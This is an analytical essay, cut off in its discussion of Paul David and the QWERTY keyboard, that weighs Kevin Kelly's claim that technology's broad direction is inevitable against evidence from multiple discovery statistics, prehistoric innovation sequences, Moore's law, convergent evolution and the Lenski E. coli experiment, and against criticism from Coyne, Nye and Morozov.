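# Kevin Kelly and His Critics on Whether Technology's Direction Is Inevitable

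## What Kelly claims and what his critics deny

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. The American writer Kevin Kelly brought a version of this view to a wide readership in two books, *What Technology Wants* (2010) and *The Inevitable* (2016). Kelly published the countercultural magazine *Whole Earth Review* from 1984 to 1990, according to the biography printed with *Kelly, Kevin* (2011), an interview with Erik Hansen for the management site tompeters!. He co-founded the technology magazine *Wired* in 1993 and was its executive editor until 1999.

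Kelly holds that the general kinds of technology arrive in roughly a set order whatever people decide, and that people then choose the particulars. He expects one of the next arrivals to be cheap artificial intelligence in almost every product. Historians, biologists and social critics argue that accident, institutions and power determine much of what he calls inevitable. How much the two sides disagree depends on what Kelly means by "inevitable", a word he uses more cautiously than his titles suggest.

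### The technium and what it "wants"

Kelly uses the word "technium" for all technology taken as one connected, self-reinforcing system, including software, accounting procedures, laws, books and films as well as machines. He groups these together because they depend on one another. In his launch-day talk on *What Technology Wants* (2010), at the Carnegie Council in New York, he held up his mobile phone and estimated that it needed about a thousand other technologies to exist. He argues that such a dense network develops tendencies of its own without anyone in it having to intend them.

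Kelly uses "want" to mean this kind of leaning. He compares the technium to a plant, which reliably bends towards light without awareness or a plan. He said in the talk that the technium has "some slight bit of autonomy", and he thinks the amount is growing. His claim is that technology as a whole drifts in certain directions whoever is inventing, funding or governing. Kelly also described a robot at the company Willow Garage that could find a socket and recharge itself, and that would go around him if he stood in its way. The robot is a weaker comparison than the plant because engineers gave it its goal, while the technium is supposed to have a direction that nobody gave it.

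The directions Kelly describes are very general. In *Chosen, Inevitable, and Contingent*, an essay from about 2009 on his blog, The Technium, he lists a dozen, including complexity, diversity, specialization, ubiquity and sentience. His book *What Technology Wants* lists thirteen, according to Derek Sivers's reading notes, and adds freedom, mutualism and emergence. Kelly believes that the same trends run through galaxies, stars and living things, and that technology therefore continues what biological evolution began. Some biologists deny that evolution has any such direction.

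Kelly also concludes from these trends that people have an obligation to increase the amount of technology. He argues that every new tool adds a choice, and that choices let people use their talents. At the launch, he said that if Mozart had been born before the piano and the symphony, the world would have lost him. Kelly's conclusion needs its own defence, because a trend could be real and still be worth resisting.

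### Form and detail

In the 2009 essay, Kelly separates two senses of "inevitable". In the weak sense, which he calls trivial, an invention only has to exist once. Every feasible invention qualifies, since some tinkerer will eventually build a prototype of almost anything. In the strong sense, a technology must come into common use and keep going "beyond the free choices of several billion humans".

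The picturephone shows how much the two senses differ. The German post office demonstrated prototypes in 1938. AT&T showed a working model at the New York World's Fair in 1964 and later sold a commercial service, which peaked at around 500 subscribers before the company dropped it for lack of interest. By the time Kelly wrote, he was making free video calls to his daughter in Shanghai, yet he could not decide whether the device had been inevitable over fifty years or was still failing to catch on. Video calls have since become routine, which favours his first reading, but that reading allows for decades of delay.

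Kelly claims inevitability only for an invention's form, meaning its general kind, and leaves open its detail, meaning its particular design and use. His standard example comes from *Progression of the Inevitable*, another 2009 essay: the electric incandescent light bulb had to come, but Edison's version, with a coil of carbonized bamboo glowing in a vacuum, did not. In 2016 he told Smithsonian Magazine, in *Wired Founder Kevin Kelly On the Technologies That Will Dominate Our Future*, that telephones and the internet were inevitable but the iPhone and Twitter were not. His main historical argument is that several people have often made the same invention independently. He draws no sharp line between form and detail. As ideas grow more specific, he writes, they become "less inevitable, more conditional, and more responsive to human volition".

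A reviewer in American Scientist saw in this "something close to platonic forms", which points to a real difficulty, because whether an invention seems inevitable depends on how abstractly we describe it. People who have electricity will probably find some way to get light from it. They are less certain to invent the incandescent bulb, and less certain still to use a bamboo filament. A vaguer description makes the claim of inevitability safer, but it also tells people less about the society they are going to live in.

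Kelly counts a great deal as "detail". Electrification was unavoidable, he argues, but its builders could have chosen alternating or direct current, low voltage for amateurs or high voltage for professionals, strong patents or none, and for-profit or nonprofit companies. Any of these choices would have taken the system in a different cultural direction. Kelly therefore leaves open much of what his critics care about most.

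In Kelly's account, three forces act on technology. Sivers's notes from the book describe them in wording close to the essay's. The "primary" force is "preordained development", which comes from the laws of physics and from the way large systems organize themselves. The second is technological history, the influence of what people have already built. The third is "society's collective free will in shaping the technium". Kelly models the scheme loosely on the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould's analysis of evolution, but replaces adaptation with deliberate human choice.

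Economists and historians call the force of history path dependence, the lasting effect of early events or choices on which technologies are later available or dominant. Kelly uses the car as an example. Because Americans had already built a road system around it, air-conditioning helped spread suburbs across the hot South. In a society without cars, air-conditioning would have had other consequences. Kelly readily accepts this influence, but he ranks history and choice below preordained development and offers no measure for checking that ranking.

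Kelly offers a rule of thumb for telling inevitable technologies from optional ones, which is to count how many long-run trends a technology advances. He tried it on eleven inventions. He judged driverless cars "inevitable, and sooner than you think", long-distance magnetic trains not inevitable at all, and male contraception certain to exist but not certain to become common. He expected to be wrong about more than one of the eleven, and he conceded that nobody can prove inevitability from a single history.

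Kelly's answer on human cloning varied. In the essay, he argued that the power to clone a person inevitably grows, but that people may decline to use it. In the 2011 interview, he denied that people have this choice, saying, "It will happen. We can't stop it."

### Kelly's own account of steering

Kelly thinks people can steer technology by deliberately changing its timing, its form or who controls its use, but he thinks bans are a poor way to do it. His blog essay *The Pro-Actionary Principle* adapts an idea that the futurist Max More drafted in 2004 as a reply to the precautionary principle, the rule that a technology must be shown to be harmless before anyone adopts it. Kelly objects that testing a technology before adoption can miss its second-order effects. Early motorists worried about brakes and exploding engines. The larger harms, such as pollution, road deaths and long commutes,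 appeared only once great numbers of people were driving, and no early test could have revealed them.

Kelly would have society try a new technology at once and go on testing it for as long as it exists. His approach has five parts: anticipate good and bad outcomes, assess continuously, rank the risks (including natural ones and those of doing nothing), compensate for harm quickly, and redirect a harmful technology instead of prohibiting it. His favourite example is DDT. Farmers who sprayed it over cotton fields did great damage to wildlife, but small amounts around houses protect people from malaria. He writes that bans on technologies "only change their address, not their identity". The argument works best for harms that build up slowly and that people can undo, and is much weaker where the first large trial could do irreversible damage.

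The Amish, the Christian communities in North America known for farming with horses, are Kelly's example of people who do choose which technologies to use. In *Amish Hackers* he rejects their reputation as enemies of technology and calls them ingenious tinkerers. *Approach Technology Like the Amish*, an article on Cal Newport's website, summarizes the procedure Kelly observed. An enthusiast asks the bishops for permission to try a new device, the bishops usually agree, and the whole community then watches how it affects what they value most. According to Sivers's notes, the Amish judge a technology by whether it strengthens family and community and keeps the outside world at a distance, and their motto is "try first and relinquish later, if need be".

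The Amish have real control over which technologies they adopt, including the ability to refuse them. Kelly does not count this as evidence against inevitability, because the Amish choose among things that other people keep inventing, and their way of life depends on the technium around them. He also thinks it severely limits their choices in life, since a girl in such a community can expect to become a housewife and a boy will not become a mathematician.

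Kelly thinks people still have some choice. He said of cloning: "Who owns it? That's what we have a choice about." He hopes people will use the choice to make technologies "convivial", by which he means modifiable by their users, transparent, flexible and easy to opt out of.

### The forecast about AI

*The Inevitable* applies the argument to the near future. Kelly sorts the coming changes into twelve trends and compares them to rain falling in a valley, where nobody can predict the path of a single drop but all the water flows down. One of the most important is "cognifying", his word for adding cheap AI, supplied over a network, to existing products and processes.

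Kelly had published an early version of the forecast in *Wired* in October 2014. David Brooks, in The New York Times' *Our machine masters* (2014), summarized it as predicting machines more modest than HAL 9000, the humanlike computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In his 2016 TED talk, *How AI Can Bring On a Second Industrial Revolution*, Kelly compared AI to electricity. A farmer once made an electric pump by adding power from the grid to a hand pump, and now someone can make a smart pump by adding AI from the cloud. He said Google was already selling AI at six cents per hundred requests. He therefore thought the business plans of the next 10,000 start-ups were easy to foresee: "Take X and add AI," as Sivers's notes on *The Inevitable* record the line.

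An excerpt from the book, *Wired Magazine Co-Founder Talks Major Artificial Intelligence Breakthroughs* (2016), gives three causes for the timing.

- **Cheap parallel computing.** Manufacturers had made graphics chips for video games so cheaply that they were almost a commodity. In 2009 Andrew Ng's team at Stanford realized that these chips could run neural networks, programs loosely modelled on brain cells, and cut a calculation of several weeks to a day.
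- **Large data.** Decades of search results, web pages and online records supplied the examples from which such programs learn.
- **Better algorithms.** In 2006 Geoffrey Hinton, then at the University of Toronto, found a way to make learning build up faster through a network's stacked layers.

From these, Kelly concluded that AI would keep improving as long as the three trends continued. This conditional forecast is based on causes he could name, and it is easier to check than his claims about galaxies.

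He was just as definite about what kind of minds would result. In *Call Them Artificial Aliens*, Kelly (2015) argued that human thinking is only one of many possible kinds, and that the most valuable machines would think in ways people cannot. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, first published in the online magazine Backchannel in 2017, he extended this into a case against superintelligence. He argued that "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning because intelligence has many dimensions, and that specialized minds will outperform one that does everything because engineers must trade one ability against another. He added that thinking alone cannot cure cancer, because experiments on living cells take months or years however clever the experimenter is. He ended by conceding, "I could be wrong about these claims".

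The forecast has four separable parts: cheap AI spreads everywhere, it comes as a utility, its minds are many and specialized, and none is general-purpose. These parts have fared very differently since. The forecast also makes the distinction between form and detail harder to maintain. Kelly says nobody can foresee how a technology will be designed, and whether machine intelligence turns out general or specialized looks like a question about design. Yet he confidently predicted specialization because it is on his list of trends.

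### Determinism and its rival

In *Ordained-Becoming*, an essay on evolution, Kelly calls his case "my argument for technological determinism", though many writers use that label as a criticism. Middlebury's *Technological Determinism*, a reference entry, splits the doctrine into two claims, that technology follows a path beyond any cultural or political influence and that it organizes society to further its own development. Kelly accepts the first claim only for technology's broad forms.

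The main rival view is that social groups and institutions choose among possible designs, so a finished technology reflects what those groups wanted and could pay for. EBSCO's *Technological determinism* gives the example of companies developing drugs because people want treatment for their illnesses. This shows that demand guides research, but not that demand could have produced any drug at all. A determinist would reply that chemistry determines which drugs are possible.

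The dispute predates Kelly. The French thinker Jacques Ellul argued in *The Technological Society* (English translation 1964) that modern technique had become a force with its own momentum. Langdon Winner examined that idea in *Autonomous Technology* (1977), and in 1994 the historians Merritt Roe Smith and Leo Marx collected the main positions in *Does Technology Drive History?* Dotson (2015) credits Winner with the first analysis of the political implications of determinism. He also describes determinism's antidemocratic slant as well recognized, since it implies that citizens have no choice to make about technology.

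Kelly quotes both Ellul and Winner, and one of the cases he takes from Winner can support either side. Reindeer herders in the Sevettijärvi region of Lapland deliberately replaced dogsleds and skis with snowmobiles, but they neither chose nor intended the social upheaval that followed. Kelly attributes the upheaval to the larger trajectory of the technium. A critic can say that the herders lacked information, and that with more of it, or with different rules about who could own and use the machines, they might have arranged things differently.

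### Four questions

The argument is clearer when split into four questions: whether a technology comes, when it comes, what form it takes, and who controls its use. Kelly firmly believes that broad kinds of technology will come. He says that an invention appears roughly when its prerequisites exist, and that a ban can delay it "in a certain area for a little while". He leaves the specific form within each kind largely open, and the question of who controls its use almost entirely open.

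A historian can agree with Kelly that somebody would have built a telephone within a few years of 1876 and still think the important fact about the telephone is who owned the network. Kelly would accept that the ownership was not inevitable, but he and his critics disagree about when people make such choices. Kelly thinks a technology arrives and society then decides what to do with it. His critics think people with money and authority make choices from the first prototype onward, and so have already shaped the technology by the time it arrives.

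People who agree that a technology will arrive can still disagree about timing. A delay of twenty years is tiny on a timescale that begins with the first stars, but it may be long enough to write a law or develop a safeguard. Who controls a technology can also affect whether it is used at all. If the few laboratories able to clone a human being all answer to regulators who forbid it, the capability may exist for decades without anyone being cloned.

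## The evidence from the history of inventions

Since nobody can re-run history to test his claim, Kelly offers three kinds of evidence in *Progression of the Inevitable*: people often make the same discovery independently, separate continents developed technologies in a similar order, and some measures of progress follow a steady curve despite attempts to shift them. He has by far the most material on independent discovery.

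### Multiple discovery

Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace both arrived at natural selection after reading Thomas Malthus on population. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray applied for telephone patents on the same day in 1876. Robert Friedel and Paul Israel, in their history of Edison's lamp, list 23 people who made incandescent bulbs before him. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of nearly 150 such multiple discoveries in 1922. According to Kelly, the psychologist Dean Simonton later combined their list with others and reached 1,546.

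Kelly reasons that if inventions depended on rare individuals, duplicate inventions would be rare. Because duplicates are common, he thinks an invention appears once its prerequisites exist, and that inventors are "replaceable conduits". Even if he is right, this shows only that inventions will exist, not that they will spread. In an excerpt from *What Technology Wants* on Gizmodo, Kelly himself uses simultaneous invention to support only the "trivial sense" of inevitability. At least three people besides Gray had built working telephones years before Bell's patent, but no telephone network followed from their work.

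A list of duplicates also leaves out every discovery that nobody made. Researchers have estimated the number of these using the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of events. The textbook chapter *The Poisson (and Related) Distributions* explains that the distribution assumes the events are independent and have a constant average rate. If possible discoveries have an average of m discoverers each in some period, the chance that exactly k people make a particular one is mᵏe⁻ᵐ/k!, where e is about 2.718 and k! means 1 × 2 × … × k. The expected shares of missed, single and duplicate discoveries can therefore differ greatly depending on m.

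| Number of discoverers | Share of possible discoveries, mean of 1 | Share of possible discoveries, mean of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.7% |
| One | 37% | 3% |
| Two | 18% | 8% |
| Three | 6% | 14% |
| Four or more | 2% | 73% |

With a mean of 1 discoverer per possible discovery, about 26% of possible discoveries have two or more discoverers, enough to fill a long catalogue, but 37% have none. With a mean of 5, fewer than 1% have none. Both distributions are Poisson, so a good fit to the curve cannot by itself show that discoveries are inevitable. That depends on the mean, and the ratio of triples to doubles in a catalogue of multiples gives a clue to it. Triples are a third as common as doubles when the mean is 1, but more common than doubles when the mean is 5.

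Simonton's results are close to the first column. According to his summaries in *Abstracts 1-199*, his 1978 paper found that a Poisson model predicts almost all the variation in two earlier lists, one by Ogburn and Thomas and the other by the sociologist Robert Merton. He concluded that scientific and technical advance is "to a large measure indeterminate", because so many possible discoveries fail to happen. In a 1986 paper he put the share of possible discoveries that nobody makes at over one third, which implies a Poisson mean below about 1.1. Kelly uses Simonton's curve to argue that luck decides who makes a discovery, but he does not mention that the same curve implies that a third of possible discoveries are never made.

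Kelly's reply is that most duplicates go unreported, because scientists drop a project when they see someone else ahead or never publish it. If the lists included only half of all discoverers, a fitted mean of 1 would correspond to a true mean of 2, and the share of discoveries that nobody made would fall from 37% to about 14%. Simonton's later computer simulations also leave this share uncertain, because several models reproduced the same pattern of doubles and triples but gave different estimates of how many discoveries nobody made.

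A discovery missed in one period may only be delayed. If the rate of discovery stays constant, a mean of 1 in one period becomes a mean of 3 over three periods, and the share of discoveries still unmade drops to 5%. Biologists ignored Gregor Mendel's 1865 work on heredity for 35 years, and then three of them rediscovered it within a few years of each other. Kelly quotes Einstein's biographer Walter Isaacson, who thought someone else would have found relativity, "but not for at least ten years or more". Kelly turns this into a lead of "maybe 10 years", which makes Isaacson's minimum sound like an estimate. Delays this long barely weaken the claim that a discovery will come, but they count against Kelly's further claim that it comes "on schedule".

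*Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) casts doubt on the Poisson model itself. Li and colleagues compared the model with four data sets, including Merton's and Simonton's, and found that in all four, discoveries with many independent finders were much more common than a Poisson curve predicts. This suggests that no single average describes all discoveries, since a few attract many researchers and most attract very few. It also weakens Simonton's estimate of the missing third. Li and colleagues still conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right conditions, and that funding and collaboration shape how and when they happen, although their data, like the older lists, contain only discoveries that somebody made.

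### What counts as the same discovery

All these counts depend on deciding when two discoveries are the same. To do this on a large scale, Li and colleagues used an index of how far later authors cite a paper without also citing the work it built on. They counted two papers as one multiple discovery if both displaced the same earlier paper in this way. The logician Alonzo Church and the mathematician Alan Turing qualify because both displaced Kurt Gödel's 1931 paper, Church with a formal calculus and Turing with an imaginary machine. As a check, the researchers found that a displacing paper and the paper it displaced shared a field 62% of the time, against 1.5% by chance. However, two papers in the same field, such as molecular biology, can report very different discoveries.

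The index can also miss real duplicates. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, showed that when one of two twin papers cites the other, that single citation can move the citing paper's score from the maximum to the minimum. They built an alternative measure from the whole citation network. The ten landmark papers on which the two measures disagreed most all involved either simultaneous discoveries or one discovery that its authors had published in two parts.

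Even the classic examples are open to dispute. Kim and colleagues list the conservation of energy as a simultaneous discovery, while *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) includes the judgement that it was "not really" one. Merton held that single discoveries are the exception and need explaining, and the same paper quotes him calling this view an "apparently incorrigible hypothesis". If every discovery made only once counts as a multiple discovery that someone cut short, no historical record could refute his view.

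Kelly applies the same reasoning to fiction. He finds several earlier stories about boy wizards, magical schools and hidden railway platforms, and concludes that without J.K. Rowling someone else would have written something like Harry Potter "in broad outlines". That may be true, but such a loose description makes the claim easy to support, and few readers would care much about the outline.

Kelly's best case comes from the Second World War, when secrecy separated the teams working on atomic energy. The physicist Spencer Weart found that six teams, one each in France, Germany and the Soviet Union and three in the United States, independently derived the four-factor formula, which physicists use to calculate whether a reactor can sustain a chain reaction. This is strong evidence that a result can follow quickly once its prerequisites exist, but weaker evidence that the prerequisites themselves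 were inevitable, because all six teams started from the same published physics of the 1930s.

The teams also wrote the formula in different notation and emphasized different factors. Four of them largely ignored it as merely theoretical. Only two built it into their experiments, and one of those went on to make the bomb. Kelly himself concludes that the particulars are "often more important to us than the inexorable".

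### How often scientists are scooped

Famous coincidences show that multiple discovery happens, but not how often. Kelly relies on a survey by the sociologist Warren Hagstrom, in which 46% of American scientists believed that others had anticipated their work once or twice over their careers, and 16% more often than that. Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, a review of the research for the newsletter New Things Under the Sun, looks at single projects. In Hagstrom's survey, 1.2% of respondents said someone had already anticipated their current project. Assuming they were on average halfway through, Clancy puts the risk of being anticipated at about 2.5% per project.

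The two results are consistent because a scientist who runs 40 projects, each with a 2.5% risk of being scooped, has a 64% chance of being scooped at least once. Being scooped is therefore common among scientists, even though most projects have no rival about to publish the same thing. Later work gives similar rates. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used confidential deposits in a database of protein structures to see which teams were working on the same problem, and found independent discovery for 2.9% of proteins.

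Simultaneous patents look rarer still. Between 1998 and 2014, the US patent office made 1,329 decisions in disputes over who had invented something first, equivalent to about 0.02% of the successful applications from that time. Kelly cites a study of such disputes in which both sides had working models within a year of each other in 70% of cases. Because the study covers only disputes, it provides very little evidence about ordinary inventions, most of which never lead to one.

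Clancy then estimates how likely an idea is to remain unpublished if a researcher abandons it. If someone else has a 2–3% chance of publishing it each year, the chance that nobody does so within twenty years is 54–67%. The calculation assumes that the annual chance never changes and that all ideas are equally attractive. The second assumption is clearly wrong, because the protein group that drew the most submissions had almost 50 times as many as the median group. If the annual chance is 10%, the chance that nobody publishes the idea within twenty years falls to 12%.

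Important ideas are therefore more likely than the average paper's findings to be discovered by someone else if one researcher misses them, as Kelly would expect. The exceptions are ideas whose importance nobody can see in advance. Few people work on them, so if one researcher gives up, the discovery may be delayed for decades.

### Separate continents

For most of prehistory, people on different continents had little or no contact, so comparing their histories is the closest we can get to re-running history. Agriculture began independently about six times. Kelly also uses a catalogue by the archaeologist John Troeng of 53 other prehistoric innovations that appeared separately in three regions (Africa, western Eurasia, and East Asia with Australia). Of these, 22 also appeared in the Americas. Kelly compared the order in which the regions acquired the innovations and found a correlation of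 0.93 for the three regions and 0.85 with the Americas included, where 1 would mean an identical order.

Much of this agreement must come from prerequisites. Nobody can weave before making thread, or make an axe before learning to work a blade. Kelly replies that other sequences have no such explanation, such as rock art always preceding sewing and metalwork always following pottery. The metalwork example is doubtful. Smelters need to control high temperatures, which potters learn to do, so this sequence may also come from a prerequisite. It also has an exception, because people around the North American Great Lakes hammered natural copper into tools long before they made pots.

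A correlation of 0.93 also allows more disorder than it seems to. If 52 inventions fell into four eras of 13, and each region made the inventions within each era in a random order, the expected rank correlation between two regions would still be 1 − (13² − 1)/(52² − 1), or about 0.94. Kelly's figure is therefore good evidence that broad stages follow one another, from stone flakes and fire to farming and metal, but it does not show that technologies follow a set order within those stages.

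The catalogue also leaves out innovations that did not recur, because it includes only those that appeared in at least three regions. Three of the regions were connected by land, and Kelly admits that there is little physical evidence that the inventions were independent. The Americas are the better test because they were much more isolated. But some of the 31 innovations missing from the American list may have arrived with the first settlers, so their absence does not mean Americans were unable to invent them.

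The historian David Nye, reviewing Kelly's book in American Scientist (2011), asks why the Maya, Aztecs and Incas never developed the wheel if technological sequences are inevitable. Kelly uses the same gap to support his case, arguing that if the Americas had imported their technology from the Old World, the wheel would surely have come with it. That is a fair argument for independent invention, but it doesn't answer Nye's question. Archaeologists have found wheeled toys in the Americas, which makes the question harder to answer, because someone there had the idea of the wheel but nobody used it to build a cart.

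The usual explanation for the lack of wheeled transport in the ancient Americas is that Mesoamerica had no large animals to pull carts and much of the Inca empire was steep. A defender of Kelly can say that the conditions were not right. This defence contradicts Kelly's claim that technology follows "a universal path" whatever natural resources a society has. If geography can keep the wheel out of use on two continents for thousands of years, the path is universal only among societies with similar surroundings. The lack of draught animals also does not explain why there were no potter's wheels or rotating millstones.

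Nye's other counterexample is Japan, which he says adopted the gun briefly and then gave it up for several centuries. He overstates the retreat, because Japanese farmers kept guns to hunt and protect their crops. Guns did lose most of their military importance during the long peace that began in the early 1600s, when Japan had a strong central government and little foreign threat. Japan rearmed quickly after American warships arrived in the 1850s. The case suggests that a society can hold back a technology for a long time, but only while it faces little threat from rivals.

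### Moore's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years, and the industry stayed close to that pace for decades. Kelly says such curves "don't waver despite attempts to shift them", which suggests to him that technology has its own laws of development.

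The other explanation is that companies made the forecast come true. Each chip maker expected its competitors to keep pace with the forecast, so it set its own targets to match. From the 1990s the industry published shared roadmaps listing the problems manufacturers would need to solve, and by when, so that suppliers could prepare equipment years ahead. Moore's law was partly a schedule, and companies spent more and more on research and factories to meet it.

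The rapid progress in transistors also depended on physics. For a long time, smaller transistors were also faster and cheaper, so each step paid for the next. No amount of planning could have produced the same curve in a technology without that property. The speed of passenger jets, for example, has barely changed since the 1960s. Physics explains why such rapid progress was possible, and investment helps to explain why it happened at that rate. A smooth curve can't show whether progress followed a law of technology or a well-kept plan, because both would look the same on a graph.

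Kelly's own history of the transistor shows how much investment mattered. Two German physicists at a Westinghouse laboratory in Paris invented it independently, two months after Bell Labs. Westinghouse saw no market for it in France and closed the laboratory, while the United States put large sums into semiconductors. The transistor would have existed either way, but how quickly semiconductors developed afterward depended on who funded them.

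### How different a second history might be

Wars have produced small re-runs of history by cutting scientists off from one another. During the First World War, Clancy reports, citations to papers from the enemy side fell by 85%, and the two sides' research subjects drifted further apart each year. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians developed different specialities. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for twenty years, and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer, before he learned that Soviet researchers had done a great deal of work on such problems. This divergence counts against the idea that knowledge has only one possible path, since separation should then have led to more duplication. It is unclear, though, how many major results either side missed.

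Clancy asks in *Are Technologies Inevitable?* what technology would look like today if history had taken a different turn soon after humans evolved. He argues that path dependence is probably strong. Inventors often combine existing ideas, and the number of possible combinations grows very quickly. With 100 components, there are 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible sets of three. People explore these combinations haphazardly. A few options then gain an early lead, often by accident, and attract the users and investment that keep them ahead.

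Clancy also sees limits to this. Most combinations may be useless, so there could be few good designs even among an enormous number of possible ones. Inventors can discover the same regularities in nature by many routes, and unlike biological evolution, they can look ahead and skip options that are unlikely to work. He therefore expects the timing, order and details of technologies to vary widely between possible histories, while the major kinds "tend to show up eventually, in one way or another".

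This comes close to Kelly's distinction between form and detail, but Clancy gives accident and choice much more weight. Kelly thinks the rough order of inventions is fixed and that most arrive on time, whereas Clancy thinks people can greatly affect both the order and the timing. He took up the question partly to find out whether governments can direct innovation, and he concludes that they probably can.

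## The objections from biology and from politics

Kelly presents technology as a continuation of biological evolution, which he thinks has a direction of its own. The blog Early Indications (2010) quotes him as writing that his argument about the technium is "easier to see" if he can first show such a direction in nature. Many biologists deny that he can show this. His political critics think the comparison with nature hides decisions that people and companies make.

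### Does evolution have a direction?

The evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne, who reviewed Kelly for The New York Times in November 2010, replied that nothing pushes evolution towards a goal. Species are on average more complex than they were when life began, but Coyne calls this a "default trend", because the first organism was so simple that its descendants could hardly become simpler. Many organisms have stayed simple, including the microbes that make up much of life on Earth, and fleas and tapeworms have lost structures their ancestors had.

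A simple model shows how an average can rise without any drive behind it. Suppose each lineage has a complexity score that starts at 0, the lowest possible. At each step the score goes up or down by 1 with equal probability, except that from 0 it can only go up. The average score is about 8 after 100 steps and about 16 after 400, although low scores are still the most common. So a rise in average complexity isn't evidence of a drive towards complexity, though it doesn't rule one out.

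Kelly knew that most biologists disagreed with him. In *My NYT review of What Technology Wants* (Why Evolution Is True, 2010), Coyne recalls that when the radio journalist Robert Krulwich told Kelly at a public event that orthodox biologists see no inherent direction in evolution, Kelly answered, "Well, they're wrong!"

Kelly has more scientific support for his claim that evolution would produce similar results if it ran again, a question Coyne himself describes as an open controversy. Kelly could be right about this even if he is wrong that evolution has goals, because evolution could keep arriving at the same results without aiming at them, just as rivers reach the sea.

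Kelly's evidence for repetition is convergent evolution, the separate evolution of similar traits in unrelated lineages. Its best-known advocate, the Cambridge palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris (2010), argues in *Evolution* that convergence is so common that evolution has "surprisingly few choices". For example, the poisonous frogs of Madagascar closely resemble the poison-arrow frogs of tropical America. Bacteria and archaea, two ancient groups of single-celled organisms, each evolved a rotating motor for swimming. Flight evolved at least twice among the theropod dinosaurs, and possibly four times.

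Coyne replies by pointing to traits that evolved only once, such as feathers, bones and the human brain. He asks why self-aware intelligence appeared in only one lineage if it is so useful. Collins, in *Kelly's What Technology Wants*, adds that convergence may show only that several lineages reached the same nearby solution. Better solutions that no lineage could reach may exist without anyone knowing.

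### An experiment in replaying evolution

In 1988 the microbiologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single clone. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount 2011) describes the method. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population into fresh liquid, where it grows a hundredfold in about 6.6 generations. Every 500 generations they freeze samples, which they can later revive. The liquid contains a little glucose for the bacteria to eat and about twelve times as much citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot take in when oxygen is present.

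The populations changed in many of the same ways. All twelve became better at growing in these conditions, evolved larger cells and lost the ability to feed on the sugar ribose. Shortly before generation 31,500, some bacteria in one population began to use the citrate. Their descendants became better at it, and the population grew to several times its former size. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) reports that none of the other eleven had done the same after 30 years of the experiment.

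Zachary Blount, who worked in Lenski's laboratory, tested whether this population had gained the ability through one extremely rare mutation or whether earlier mutations had made the ability more likely to evolve. He revived bacteria from different points in the population's history and let them evolve again. He found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor. If every cell had the same chance of becoming one, that chance was below about 1 in 2.8 trillion, with 95% confidence. Another 9 trillion cells, from 60 clones that lived in the first 15,000 generations, also produced none. Later clones were significantly more likely to produce citrate users, so Blount concluded that the new ability depended on the population's particular history.

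A later paper, *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation*, suggests that part of that history was the population's earlier adaptation to feeding on acetate that other bacteria released. This seems to have altered its metabolism so that taking in citrate became slightly useful rather than harmful.

Other researchers got citrate users much faster. In *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection* (2016), Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich describe obtaining 46 independent mutants, some in as few as 12 generations. They either made citrate the only food or supplied a little glucose or glycerol and waited a week between transfers, so the bacteria spent days with little but citrate. Even Lenski's starting strain produced citrate users within 63 days. The researchers concluded that Lenski's conditions had made the change look rare. Minnich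 and Hovde repeated the argument in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (2025), while acknowledging that Lenski and others consider their experiments irrelevant to what happened in his flasks.

Both results can be right. With daily transfers, early and late bacteria behaved differently in Blount's tests, so history made a measurable difference. History mattered much less when citrate was almost the only food. How repeatable an outcome is seems to depend partly on how strongly the environment rewards it.

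Conway Morris had already responded to the citrate result, calling the contingency "genuine, but of only parochial relevance". He pointed out that most other microbes can use citrate, and that wild *E. coli* can do so with genes carried on plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria pass to one another. This is a good argument that life somewhere will use citrate, but it is less helpful for predicting what a particular population will do. Eleven of Lenski's twelve populations had not evolved the ability after 30 years.

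Evolution may also be more predictable in outline than in detail, much as Kelly says technology is. Orgogozo (2015), in *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century*, argues that nobody can predict individual mutations, but that some regularity appears at higher levels over long periods. Steven Rose gives an example in the London Review of Books. When researchers moved drab guppies to pools without predators, the males evolved bright spots within a few generations. When others repeated the experiment, the males also became conspicuous, but by becoming iridescent instead.

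If Conway Morris is right, many problems have only a few good solutions, and separate societies will tend to find the same ones. That would support Kelly's view of which broad kinds of technology appear, but not of when, since lineages can take millions of years to converge. If Coyne is right, technology could still be more predictable than life, because inventors plan ahead and copy one another. Biology therefore can't settle whether technology's direction is inevitable.

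Blount points out that related species may evolve the same trait because their shared ancestry leaves them few alternatives, in which case the repetition is itself a result of history. This suggests caution about Kelly's list of simultaneous inventions. The six wartime teams that derived the same reactor formula may be a similar case, since they all worked from the physics of the 1930s.

### Early leads and powerful backers

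Evgeny Morozov, a writer on technology and politics, argued in *e-Salvation*, published in The New Republic in March 2011, that Kelly's analogy between technology and biological evolution fails even if evolution has a direction. To show that technologies evolve as species do, he says, Kelly would have to find technological counterparts to variation, selection and retention, the basic elements of Darwin's theory. Kelly instead compares the results, such as greater complexity and diversity. Morozov thinks economics usually better explains why one technology beats another, since an inferior design can win through an early lead or powerful backers.

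Morozov's example is the QWERTY keyboard, which came into use in the 1870s. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936, which Morozov says is faster and causes fewer errors. But by then offices had many QWERTY typists and did not want to pay to retrain them.

The economic historian Paul David had made the case famous in a 1985 article. Typists learned the layout that most employers had, and employers bought the machines that most typists could use. David concluded that early accidents could lock an industry into an inferior standard in this way. He cited US Navy tests in which faster typing on Dvorak's layout repaid the cost of retraining within ten days.

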